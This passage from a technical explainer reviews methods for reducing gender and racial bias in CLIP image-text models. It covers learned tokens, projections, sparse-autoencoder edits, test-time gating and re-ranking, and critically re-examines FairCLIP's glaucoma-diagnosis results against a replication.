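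The training has two parts. A small classifier tries to predict a person's gender from the scores that their picture gets on ten queries, such as "A photo of a smart person", and the tokens change so as to make it fail. (A later method, FairCLIP, replaces the classifier with a direct penalty on the distance between the groups' score distributions.) Meanwhile, CLIP's usual contrastive loss, computed on captioned photographs from Flickr30K, keeps matching pairs above mismatched ones. In effect the tokens minimise

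$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$ is the contrastive loss and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The classifier and the tokens take turns, training for ten batches each.

#### Each loss on its own

Berg and colleagues also ran an ablation, training the tokens with each loss separately. The results are the clearest evidence that alignment and score parity can change independently. The percentages in brackets are relative changes.

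| Training of the tokens | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | Flickr Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no tokens | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.247 (+6%) | 90.6% (+5%) |
| Classifier only | 0.073 (−69%) | 64.2% (−25%) |
| Both | 0.113 (−52%) | 88.5% (+3%) |

The contrastive loss improved search but made the skew slightly worse. Training against the classifier removed most of the skew but reduced recall by a quarter. Using both losses halved the skew and raised recall a little. In a balanced collection, the more common gender's share of the top thousand results would fall from about 63% to 54% with training against the classifier alone, and to 56% with both losses.

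Of the four versions, the one trained on the contrastive loss has the best recall but the most skew, and the one with the least skew has the worst search results. A developer who checked only one of these measures would have chosen the version that did worst on the other.

#### The trivial solution

Relying on the classifier alone is risky because it can only guess when a model gives every image-text pair the same score, even though such a model is useless. Berg and colleagues call this a trivial solution.

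The contrastive loss penalizes that solution. With constant scores, the softmax gives each of the $N$ candidates a probability of $1/N$, so the loss is $\ln N$, or about 5.5 for a batch of 256. A model that ranks true pairs first has a much lower loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts. When Berg and colleagues set it to 0.0001 or less, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68% to about 55%.

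Training only two tokens also limits the damage, because they contain so few parameters. When Berg and colleagues instead used the classifier's errors to train the last layers of the text encoder, skew rose from 0.233 to 0.691. The maximum skew for two groups is 0.693, so the top thousand faces were almost all of one gender. When they trained layers of both encoders, skew was 0.688 and Recall@5 fell to 18.6%.

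A likely explanation is that the objective rewards the model for the classifier's mistakes, and the model can cause mistakes by reversing the link between gender and score as well as by removing it. If the classifier has learned that high scores mean "man", giving women the high scores makes it wrong almost every time. The ranking then separates men and women as much as before, but with women at the top.

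#### How much the ablation proves

The recall figures overstate both the damage from the classifier and the benefit of the contrastive loss. Adding two untrained tokens alone lowered Recall@5 from 85.9% to 70.1%, because the tokens shift the text vectors away from where CLIP's training put them. Most of the fall to 64.2% therefore comes from the tokens rather than the attempt to hide gender.

Recall improved after training on Flickr30K's training set, and the test used other photographs from the same collection. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The tokens probably learned the style of Flickr captions and did not improve alignment in general.

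This also affects the comparison with CLIP-clip. Berg and colleagues ran a mild version of CLIP-clip that reached a skew of 0.122 with a Flickr recall of 82.6%, which looks clearly worse than the 0.113 and 88.5% of their own method. But the two methods are nearly level on ImageNet, where both lost about 1% accuracy. These objections don't change the main conclusion, because skew fell by half with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy.

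### Projecting gender out of the text

A vector can also lose its gender information along a direction, which usually combines many entries. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, find the direction with words alone, so they need no labelled pictures. They encode texts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", put the vectors in the columns of a matrix $A$, and multiply every query's vector by

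$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

This projection removes whatever part of the query lies in the space that the columns of $A$ span.

Suppose pictures of men average 0.15 along some gender direction, pictures of women average −0.15, and the text "a smart person" has a component of 0.10 along it. That component adds 0.015 to the men's average score and subtracts 0.015 from the women's, which makes a gap of 0.03. Projecting the gender direction out of the text embedding sets the component to zero and removes this part of the gap, but not any part that comes from other directions.

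Two short texts give only a rough estimate of the right direction, so Chuang and colleagues add a calibration step. They take pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", with vectors $u$ and $w$, and look for the matrix $P$ that minimises

$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{(u,w)}\|P(u-w)\|^2$$

where the mean runs over all the pairs and $\lambda$ is again a weight. The first term keeps $P$ close to the simple projection, and the second makes the two texts in each pair coincide. The solution has a closed formula, so there is nothing to train.

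Calibration helped in Chuang and colleagues' tests on photos of blond and dark-haired celebrities. With the ViT-L/14 encoder, the lowest accuracy for any combination of hair colour and gender was 72.8% originally, 71.1% with the simple projection and 76.1% with calibration. On FairFace, calibration halved gender skew for ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102. For ViT-L/14, racial skew fell from 0.768 to 0.461 but gender skew fell only from 0.206 to 0.200, so the paper's description of the reduction as significant across attributes and models is not true of gender on ViT-L/14.

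### Removing a whole subspace

Removing one direction is seldom enough. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), Zhao, Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict gender from CLIP's image vectors for FairFace. They then tried two repairs and retrained the classifiers. SFID, which resembles CLIP-clip, replaces the 100 entries that best predict gender with neutral values. Their own method, SPD, removes directions.

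| Change to the image vectors | Accuracy at reading gender |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| SFID, 100 of 512 entries replaced | 94.0% |
| SPD, 1 direction removed | 92.9% |
| SPD, 5 directions removed | 67.7% |
| SPD, 10 directions removed | 59.3% |

Always guessing "man" would be right about 53% of the time. Replacing a fifth of the entries barely hid gender, because the same information is spread redundantly over the rest.

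SPD trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats the process with a new classifier on what is left. It then fills the removed directions with the average values of pictures whose gender was hard to predict. Every picture gets the same values, so this step can't bring back the difference between groups.

In a search test on Flickr30K with gender-neutral captions, removing five directions lowered the skew of ViT-B/32 from 0.172 to 0.070, and Recall@1 rose from 58.9% to 59.7%. Skew here compares the top 100 results with the make-up of the collection, so it corresponds closely to score parity.

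SFID did almost as well on the same test, with a skew of 0.074, and the spread between runs was about 0.06 for both methods. Yet after SFID, a classifier could still identify gender from the FairFace vectors 94% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the skew of a search. Score parity requires only that scores for neutral queries not depend on gender information. The image vectors can still contain that information, and a search for "a mother" needs it.

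### Editing pictures and text together

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) calls the loss of alignment "over-debiasing" and attributes it to methods that treat images and text unequally. Association tests on CLIP partly supported this explanation. The image vectors showed a significant link between men and careers, while the significant biases in the text vectors concerned race and the association of gender with science. CLIP-clip deletes the same entries from both sets of vectors, which assumes that both encode the biases there.

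Their method trains an added module to estimate the biased part of each vector, then subtracts that part. To make the two kinds of bias comparable, the module compares each biased part with a long queue of recent texts or pictures, and training makes the resulting patterns of similarity more alike. A second objective swaps the gendered word in a text such as "a photo of a female dancer" and trains both versions to have the same similarities to pictures as the original.

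The explanation for over-debiasing does not fit every method. For an orthogonal projection $P$, such as Chuang and colleagues' simple version, the algebra gives

$$(Pt)\cdot v=t\cdot(Pv)=(Pt)\cdot(Pv)$$

for any text vector $t$ and image vector $v$. Projecting only the text therefore produces the same products as projecting both, apart from the final rescaling to length 1. If such a projection harms alignment, the main reason has to be that the removed directions also carried useful content.

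### Switching off features

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) try to separate gender from that other content before removing it. Their method, DebiasLens, uses a sparse autoencoder. This network represents a vector using many more features than the vector has dimensions, with only a few active at once, and then reconstructs the vector from them. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept.

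An and colleagues train the autoencoder without group labels, then use labels to find features that are active for at least 90% of the examples from one group and less than 90% of those from every other group. For each group, they set the strongest such feature to zero and reconstruct the vector. The final vector is a mixture of 60% reconstruction and 40% original.

Switching off gender features in an autoencoder lowered gender skew on adjectives for ViT-B/16 from 0.219 to 0.071 when applied to the text encoder, and to 0.142 when applied to the image encoder. In a control experiment on the image encoder that used only the autoencoder's reconstruction and none of the original vector, skew was 0.105 with gender features switched off and 0.106 with random features switched off. Passing the vectors through the autoencoder therefore seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in the image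 encoder.

For the other attributes, switching off the targeted features compared more favorably with switching off random ones. Switching off age features gave an age skew of 0.727, compared with 0.901 for random features, and for race the figures were 0.435 and 0.576.

The mixture also lowered accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished categories. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.5% with 60% reconstruction of the image vectors, to 88.6% with 80%, and to 59.1% with reconstruction alone. Because the test is so easy, a two-point loss there could mean a larger one on a harder benchmark.

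### Correcting one query at a time

All of these methods apply the same change to every query, including "a photo of a dog". Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, decide for each query whether to correct at all. Their system finds the best match $y^*$ for the query $q$ and checks whether

$$s(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}s(a,y^*)<0.02$$

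where $A$ is a set of examples of the protected groups, such as short texts naming them. If the best match fits the group texts nearly as well as it fits the query, the system treats the query as sensitive.

For a sensitive search query, the method takes the 1,024 highest-scoring pictures and estimates which demographic group each belongs to. It then adjusts the text encoder in ten small steps that reward good matches, as scored by a larger CLIP model, and penalise pictures from groups with more than an equal share of the 1,024. For other queries, it only rewards good matches. The encoder returns to its original state after each query.

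On UTKFace, the correction cut ViT-B/16's gender skew from 0.114 to 0.051, while ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%. Most of the accuracy gain came from using a larger model as the judge. When Han and colleagues used a judge of the same size, skew was just as low, at 0.050, but accuracy was only 68.7%. The correction increases the time for a sensitive query from 4.5 to 467 milliseconds.

The check flagged 99.9% of the queries on UTKFace and 0.1% of those on ImageNet, so it can distinguish a task about faces from one about everyday objects. Because Han and colleagues counted every UTKFace query as needing correction, these results don't show whether the check can distinguish "a smart person" from "a mother".

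### Re-ranking the results

The simplest repair is to change the list of results without changing the model. An and colleagues mention a method by Kong and colleagues that uses a ready-made classifier of people's attributes to assemble a balanced set of results. In the example of the ten portraits, a re-ranker could take the highest-scoring man, then the highest-scoring woman, and continue alternating. The top four would then contain two men and two women, even though all five men score higher than all five women.

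Re-ranking can meet any target exactly if the group labels are right, and it doesn't reduce the model's image-text alignment because it leaves the vectors unchanged. It also leaves the scores unchanged, so the model still fails score parity. A filter that keeps every picture scoring above 0.24 would keep the five men and no women, however the search page orders the results. Re-ranking also requires a known or guessed gender for everyone in the collection, and a way to identify the queries it should leave alone.

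### Checking a repaired model

#### Alignment against the original

The first check is to run the original and debiased models on the same image-text alignment benchmark, preferably one unrelated to the data used for debiasing. Han and colleagues did this for four debiasing methods applied to ViT-B/16, using labelled faces from FairFace for the methods that need them.

| Repair | Gender skew, FairFace | Gender skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
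|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.478 | 68.0% |
| Text projection | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1% |
| Joint image and text | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.1% |
| Test-time gating | 0.082 | 0.114 | 70.3% |

Only the text projection lost more than half a point of ImageNet accuracy, so over-debiasing was mild for most of the methods. But ImageNet contains few pictures of people, so measuring recall for each group on captioned photographs of people would be more likely to reveal a loss of detail about them. CLIP-clip reduced recall for text-to-image search on Flickr from 85.5% to 83.0%.

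#### Queries the repair has not seen

Berg and colleagues trained on ten adjectives and tested on 33, including those ten. An and colleagues tested on occupations, activities and stereotypes, which are less similar to the training queries. The table gives gender skew on FairFace for ViT-B/16.

| Repair | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
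| Learned tokens | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| Text projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| DebiasLens, text encoder | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| DebiasLens, image encoder | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |

The learned tokens nearly halved the skew on adjectives, the kind of query they were trained on, but reduced it by only about a tenth on occupations and hardly at all on activities. The text projection increased the skew on occupations and stereotypes. A skew of 0.520 on stereotypes means that one gender makes up about 84% of the top thousand results, compared with 69% for the original model.

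Projecting out the gender direction can increase skew if that direction was offsetting another association. Suppose a query's component along the gender direction favours women by 0.01, while its association with short hair favours men by 0.03. The net gap is 0.02 in men's favour. Removing the gender component raises it to 0.03.

#### Another set of photographs

Berg and colleagues also trained the tokens on one set of face images and tested them on another. For these tests, they trained against the classifier alone, the version that lost a quarter of its recall, so the results don't directly apply to the recommended combination.

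| Trained on | Change in skew on FairFace | Change in skew on UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | −69% | −37% |
| UTKFace | −8% | −35% |

The results measured on UTKFace are not very informative, because skew on that dataset was close to chance before training. After training on FairFace, NDKL on UTKFace rose by 17% while MaxSkew fell. The fall of only 8% on FairFace after training on UTKFace is more informative. Berg and colleagues suggest that this fall was small because UTKFace is a smaller dataset. Another reason may be that CLIP's scores on UTKFace show so little gender skew that training had little to correct.

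Reductions in bias are even harder to carry over from cropped faces to full scenes. In Han and colleagues' comparison, CLIP-clip more than halved the skew on FairFace's cropped faces but left it unchanged on FACET's full scenes. The joint method cut the skew by 63% on FairFace and 7% on FACET.

Test-time gating is the exception, with a skew of 0.114 on FACET, but it is designed to produce equal shares rather than score parity. About two-thirds of the people in FACET are labeled masculine. If the tested pictures had the same mix, perfect parity would produce a skew of about 0.29. At a skew of 0.114, neither gender has more than about 56% of the top thousand, so with that mix, women's pictures would have to reach the top thousand at 1.6 or more times the rate of men's.

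#### Another attribute

Reducing gender bias can also change how the model treats race or age. After Berg and colleagues trained on gender labels alone, racial skew on FairFace fell from 0.549 to 0.332. Even perfect parity would give about 0.29 on this measure, so the training removed most of the avoidable skew.

They call this encouraging, but the version they tested had also lost a quarter of its recall. Its text vectors may simply have become less informative, which would shrink skew for every attribute at once. Testing the combined version on race would help to separate the two explanations.

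The side effects are mixed. In a test with offensive labels, the same kind of repair reduced the share of White faces that CLIP put into crime-related categories from 26.9% to 14.9%, and the share also fell for every other racial group. But the share put into non-human categories such as "animal" rose from 0.2% to 0.8% for both Black and White faces.

Removing directions for one attribute can also unintentionally erase another. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten age directions from the image vectors, the accuracy of predicting gender from them dropped from 94.7% to 55.5%. Removing ten gender directions left race and age almost as easy to predict as before.

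#### Queries that name the attribute

A model should still find women when someone searches for "a mother" after its bias is reduced. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in earlier methods, which lose information about an attribute, such as gender, even when the text states it. Its own method changes only the vectors of texts that don't mention the attribute. Recognising those texts takes care, since "mother" indicates a gender without containing the word "female".

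Some methods lose useful information by design. Chuang and colleagues measured the distance between the male and female versions of a job text, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". After calibration, the average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.16 on jobs they had not used for fitting. They count this as success, but a user who types "a female doctor" wants the model to distinguish the two.

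Zhao and colleagues measured the effect in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that uses CLIP text encoders. They asked for pictures of "a man" or "a woman" in various jobs and used another model to check whether each image showed the requested gender. The error rate was 2.4% for the original system, 42.5% with Berg and colleagues' tokens, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, and 0.8% with SPD.

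Berg and colleagues designed their tokens for search, not image generation, so this is a harsh test. It is still a useful warning to anyone who reuses a debiased text encoder for another task. The tokens did not even balance the pictures for neutral requests, such as "a person who works as a nurse". In sets of ten pictures per job, the more common gender made up 83% on average, both with and without the tokens. SPD reduced that only to 79%, while choosing each picture's gender by a fair coin flip would give about 62%.

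To check whether reducing bias made a search model worse at queries that specify a gender, a tester can run a few dozen of them, such as "a mother" and "a father", before and after the change. The tester then compares the share of top results that show the right gender.

#### Later tasks

Developers often build other systems on CLIP, such as chatbots that answer questions about pictures. Ramos and colleagues examined whether a less biased CLIP leads to a less biased system. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy and different levels of bias, and connected each one's image encoder to the same language model. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only a small network between them. They compared each CLIP model's bias with the resulting system's bias in captioning and question answering.

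None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the CLIP models becoming more alike, because the small network adapts them all to the same language model. In their measurements, the average similarity between how the models arranged a set of pictures rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it.

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. It also compared models with different pretraining and did not test any method for reducing bias after training. Its result gives developers no reason to assume that a fairer CLIP will make a chatbot fairer, but bias could still carry over from one to the other.

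Systems like these use only CLIP's image encoder. A repair to the image vectors can affect their results, but learned tokens and text projections cannot, because they leave that encoder unchanged. An and colleagues inserted DebiasLens into the image encoder of a finished chatbot, LLaVA-1.5, and compared how often it answered "yes" to each question for pictures of men and of women. The share of questions with a significant difference fell from 62% to 50%, and the chatbot's score on a general test stayed about the same.

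### Combining both properties in one score

With so many checks, a single number is tempting. Zhang and colleagues propose ABLE (Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation), the harmonic mean of an accuracy term and a fairness term:

$$\text{ABLE}=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{acc}}+\dfrac{1}{e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}}}$$

Han and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy, written as a fraction, and multiply the result by 100. The fairness term $e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}$ equals the desired share of the most over-represented group divided by its actual share, so it is 1 when every group has its desired share.

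ABLE uses a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two terms, so the trivial solution scores poorly. A collapsed model with perfect balance and 0.1% accuracy would score only 0.2 out of 100.

Between less extreme models, however, accuracy can hide bias. Take two invented models and an attribute with seven groups, each with a target of one-seventh:

| | Accuracy | MaxSkew | Fairness term | ABLE | Largest group's share |
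|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80.0% | 0.70 | 0.497 | 61.3 | 29% |
| Model B | 63.4% | 0.55 | 0.577 | 60.4 | 25% |

Model A scores higher, although its results are more skewed. The problem is worse for gender, because with two groups and equal targets the fairness term can't fall below 0.5. A model with 80% accuracy that returns only men scores 61.5, slightly higher than the 61.1 for a perfectly balanced model with 44% accuracy.

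Published values of ABLE also need recalculating. For racial bias on UTKFace, Han and colleagues report 63.3 for the original ViT-B/16, but its accuracy of 68.31% and skew of 0.575 give 61.7. The discrepancy is larger for the version that corrects every query instead of only the sensitive ones. They report an ABLE of 58.2 for it, below the 61.5 of a version with no correction for bias, but the formula gives 66.4, which is higher than both.

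Their selective method still scores higher than both, at 77.4. But ABLE can rise even when accuracy falls sharply, as it did when correcting every query lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 54.0%.

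## When equal score distributions do not make decisions fair

Making a model's image-text similarity scores more alike across demographic groups can leave its decisions as unequal as before. The best-documented case comes from medicine, where each decision can be checked against the patient's diagnosis. One research group reported that making CLIP's scores more alike across groups made its glaucoma diagnoses fairer and more accurate. In a replication a year later, the scores also became more alike, but the diagnoses became neither fairer nor more accurate.

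### What FairCLIP makes equal

For *FairCLIP*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024) assembled records of 10,000 patients at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a hospital in Boston. Each record has a scan of the back of the eye, an ophthalmologist's note, and the patient's race, gender, ethnicity and preferred language. A visual field test determined which patients counted as having glaucoma, a disease that can cause irreversible blindness. Borderline patients fall into neither the glaucoma nor the non-glaucoma category.

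CLIP's text encoder accepts only short texts, so GPT-4 summarised each note in at most 180 characters, with an instruction to include whether the patient had glaucoma. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on 7,000 scan-note pairs with the usual contrastive loss and an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_{a}W_\epsilon(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_a)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of similarity scores between scans and their own notes, $\mathcal{D}_a$ is the same distribution for group $a$ alone, and $W_\epsilon$ is the Sinkhorn distance between the two distributions.

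The Sinkhorn distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Suppose three patients in a group have scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28, and three patients who represent everyone have 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30. The cheapest way to turn the first set into the second is to move each score up by 0.02. If the cost of a move is its length, the average cost is 0.02. In general,

$$W_\epsilon(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_a)=\min_{\gamma}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{(p,q)\sim\gamma}[c(p,q)]+\epsilon H(\gamma)\big\}$$

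where $\gamma$ is a plan that says how much to move from each score $p$ to each score $q$, and $c(p,q)$ is the cost of that move. Without the last term this is the Wasserstein distance. $H$ is smallest when the plan spreads each score over all the destinations in proportion, and including it makes the minimum quicker to compute. At each training step, the method estimates $\mathcal{D}_a$ from 32 patients in each group.

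To diagnose a new patient, the model compares the scan with two prompts, "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma", and picks the one with the higher score. It gets no diagnosis labels in training, although the summaries often state the diagnosis.

### The original results

Luo and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random patient with glaucoma gets a higher glaucoma score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. One of their fairness measures is the parity gap, the largest difference between groups in the share of patients the model flags as having glaucoma. The table gives the gap in percentage points, first for ordinary fine-tuning and then for FairCLIP.

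| Attribute | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 15.35 → 6.07 | 10.10 → 17.79 |
| Gender | 4.34 → 0.84 | 2.93 → 5.82 |
| Ethnicity | 8.86 → 9.12 | 7.78 → 9.44 |
| Language | 11.11 → 7.34 | 7.62 → 11.63 |

AUC rose for every attribute. For race, it rose from 67.84 to 70.24 with the smaller encoder and from 67.83 to 69.88 with the larger one. But the parity gap fell in only three of the eight comparisons, and with the larger encoder it rose for every attribute. Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe a significant improvement in both fairness and accuracy.

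Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the runs varied a lot. For race, the fall with ViT-B/16 is about 2.3 times its standard error, and the rise with ViT-L/14 is about 1.3 times its standard error. With so few runs, neither change is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The supplement to *FairCLIP* reports a second test, in which the models were fine-tuned end to end. AUC was higher with FairCLIP in all eight comparisons, but the parity gap was higher in six of them. For race with ViT-B/16, the gap nearly doubled, from 5.85 to 11.38.

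### The replication

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found that the published code differs from the paper. For scan $i$, the code uses the $i$-th diagonal entry of $IT^{\top}TI^{\top}$ instead of the scan's score with its own note. The rows of $I$ and $T$ are the image and text vectors, so that entry equals $\sum_j s_{ij}^2$, the sum of the scan's squared scores with all the notes in the batch. In a batch of 32, all but one of those terms come from other patients' notes.

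The code also divides a group's values by their sum before computing the distance, so a group whose values were all 10% lower than another's would get the same distance. Finally, the code picked the best version of a model by its test-set results, although the researchers had set aside 1,000 other patients for validation. Choosing this way tends to make results look better than they would be on new patients.

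Bakker and colleagues corrected the model selection and ran the published code three times for each attribute. They kept the original settings because their own search found nothing better. With ViT-B/16 and the penalty on race, they got these results:

| | CLIP before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, Asian patients | 3,103 | 4,782 | 29 |
| Distance, Black patients | 1,503 | 12,182 | 31 |
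| Distance, white patients | 69 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Parity gap for race | – | 8.75 | 11.77 |
| AUC | – | 70.14 | 66.34 |

The distances are in the code's own units, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. The penalty reduced the distance for Asian patients, as designed, to about a hundredth of its original value, but the diagnoses did not become fairer or more accurate.

The loss of accuracy is better established than the increase in the parity gap. The 3.8-point drop in AUC is nearly three times its standard error, while the 3-point rise in the gap is well under one standard error. With this encoder, FairCLIP had a lower AUC than ordinary fine-tuning for all four attributes, but its parity gap was larger for race and gender and smaller for ethnicity and language. The replication therefore shows that a very large reduction in the distance did not consistently narrow the parity gap,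 but it doesn't show that FairCLIP makes diagnoses less fair.

In another comparison, a model trained with the penalty on language had a race parity gap of 6.77, against 11.77 for one trained with the penalty on race, even though the first model's distances for the racial groups were no smaller. The runs varied too much to rank the two models, but if smaller distances reliably made diagnoses fairer, training on race should have had the advantage.

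The coding differences probably don't explain the failure either. Bakker and colleagues wrote their own version that follows the paper's description. On race, its parity gap was 12.63 and its AUC was only 59.54. It did better on gender, the attribute they had used to tune it. Its gap there was 1.57, compared with 2.97 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the two AUCs were almost the same.

#### Other runs of FairCLIP

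Two later papers used FairCLIP as a baseline for their own methods and tested it on the same patients. In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) found, as Luo and colleagues had, that the penalty reduced the race gap, but they also found that it reduced AUC. In *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) compared eight groups defined by combinations of age, gender and race, so their gaps are larger.

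| Study | AUC without and with the penalty | Parity gap without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 67.8 → 70.2 | 15.4 → 6.1 |
| Bakker and colleagues | 70.1 → 66.3 | 8.8 → 11.8 |
| Elhabebe and colleagues | 68.4 → 66.5 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 71 → 67 | 41 → 39 |

Only the original study found that the penalty raised AUC. The evidence on parity is mixed, and FairCLIP may reduce the race gap somewhat while lowering accuracy.

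#### Faces instead of eyes

Bakker and colleagues also tried the penalty on FairFace. The dataset has no captions, so they wrote one for each of 11,000 training pictures, stating the person's age, race and gender. They then used a small CLIP model to label gender in 10,954 other pictures.

AUC was about 98% with or without the penalty. With the penalty on race, the parity gap between racial groups barely changed, from 22.7 to 22.4. The gap between age groups fell from 29.7 to 27.0 with the penalty on race alone and to 26.7 with the penalty on both age and race, so adding age made little difference.

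#### Equity-scaled AUC

Both studies also report equity-scaled AUC, which combines accuracy and fairness in one number. Luo and colleagues relied on it most when they analysed bias in models trained without the penalty. The *FairCLIP* supplement defines it as

$$\text{ES-AUC}=\frac{\text{AUC}}{1+\sum_a|\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_a|}$$

where $\text{AUC}_a$ is the AUC within group $a$. Bakker and colleagues print a minus sign in the denominator, which would reward a model for larger differences between groups. Their numbers fit the plus sign. For ordinary fine-tuning, AUC was 0.7014 overall, 0.6717 for women and 0.7405 for men. The differences add up to 0.0688, and $0.7014/1.0688$ is 0.656, the value they report. With a minus sign it would be 0.753.

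Even with the correct sign, equity-scaled AUC can fail to reveal unequal decisions. A group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks that group's patients. If every Asian patient's glaucoma score rose by 0.03, their AUC would stay the same, but the model would flag more of them. For race with ViT-L/14, Luo and colleagues reported that equity-scaled AUC improved from 63.5 to 66.5 while the parity gap grew from 10.10 to 17.79.

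### Why smaller distances may not help

#### The penalty and the diagnosis use different scores

FairCLIP's penalty applies to a scan's score with the patient's own note, while the diagnosis depends on the scan's scores with two short prompts. The penalty is therefore closer to requiring that semantic alignment be equally strong in every group. It does not penalize departures from score parity, which concerns the scores of different people's pictures with the same text.

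Matched scores also don't indicate who is ill. A scan of a diseased eye can score 0.30 with a note that describes glaucoma, and a scan of a healthy eye can score 0.30 with a note that rules it out. If everyone in one group had glaucoma and nobody in another did, the two groups' matched scores could still have identical distributions, with a distance of zero between them. An accurate model would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, a parity gap of 100 percentage points.

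This proves that the penalty can't guarantee equal rates of diagnosis. The claim that the mismatch caused the disappointing results is an inference. The prompts resemble parts of the notes, so the two kinds of score are probably related in practice. A direct test would apply the same penalty to the difference between the two prompt scores, which none of these studies did.

Some of the notes also state demographics. Elhabebe and colleagues quote one that begins by describing an 81-year-old white, non-Hispanic man. Contrastive training rewards a model for detecting age, gender or race in an eye scan, because this helps it match the scan to such a note. They used a language model to remove these details from the notes or replace them with random ones. With their method, training on rewritten notes alone gave an average parity gap of just over 5 points, compared with 7 to 9 points when one of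 each patient's two texts was the original note.

#### Equal distributions allow unequal errors

Suppose the penalty did apply to the diagnostic score and made its distribution identical in every group. The model could still miss many more sick patients in one group than in another. The earlier example with 40 and 20 sick people showed this for groups with different rates of illness, but it can happen with equal rates too. In this invented case, 40 patients in each group score above the cut-off and 60 score below it:

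| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with glaucoma | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged patients | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who have glaucoma | 36 | 20 |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 7% | 33% |

The parity gap is zero even though half the sick patients in group B go undetected, because the score distribution shows only how many patients get each score, not which ones.

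The published results probably include an example of this. Luo and colleagues found that FairCLIP cut the parity gap across language groups from 11.11 to 7.34 with ViT-B/16, while the difference in equalized odds, which compares the groups' error rates, stayed at about 17. Elhabebe and colleagues found almost no change in the language parity gap with FairCLIP, but the difference in equalized odds rose from about 14 to 20.

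Parity is also a doubtful goal for this disease. According to Zhang and colleagues, the share of patients with glaucoma in the Boston data ranges from 26.6% among young Asian men to 76.9% among older Black men. A perfect model would flag those two groups at rates about 50 percentage points apart.

A model can also use group membership in place of evidence from the scan, as in the earlier example of the nurses. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a model with ordinary fine-tuning missed glaucoma in 35 of the 37 white women under 60 who had it, and in 39 of the 60 non-white men over 60 who had it. The disease was less common among the younger women (34%) than among the older men (55%). The model may have treated membership in a lower-risk group as evidence of health, though the younger patients may also have had milder disease.

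#### Small groups give noisy estimates

The data include 7,690 white patients, 1,491 Black patients and 819 Asian patients. If the 2,000 test patients have the same mix, about 164 of them are Asian. A model that flags half of each racial group in the long run has no true parity gap, but on a test set of this size, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points. Luo and colleagues report a gap close to that for FairCLIP, 6.07 points. Their standard deviations don't include this source of error, because they come from retraining the model and not from sampling new patients.

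The problem is much worse for language, because only 1.7% of the patients prefer Spanish and 0.8% another language, or about 34 and 16 people in the test set. One changed diagnosis among the 16 moves that group's rate by 6 percentage points. Bakker and colleagues trained a version of FairCLIP on race and gender together that also shrank the distance for Spanish speakers, from 28,872 with ordinary fine-tuning to 42. But its language parity gap was 20.19, compared with 7.35 for ordinary fine-tuning. This result depends on about 50 patients, so it is weak evidence against the idea behind FairCLIP despite the large difference.

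Small groups also make the penalty noisy, since each step estimates a distribution from 32 scores. This is unlikely to be the main problem, because the distances Bakker and colleagues report come from the test set, so the penalty reduced them on new patients despite the noise. Small samples better explain why the studies disagree about the parity gap than why the penalty didn't help.

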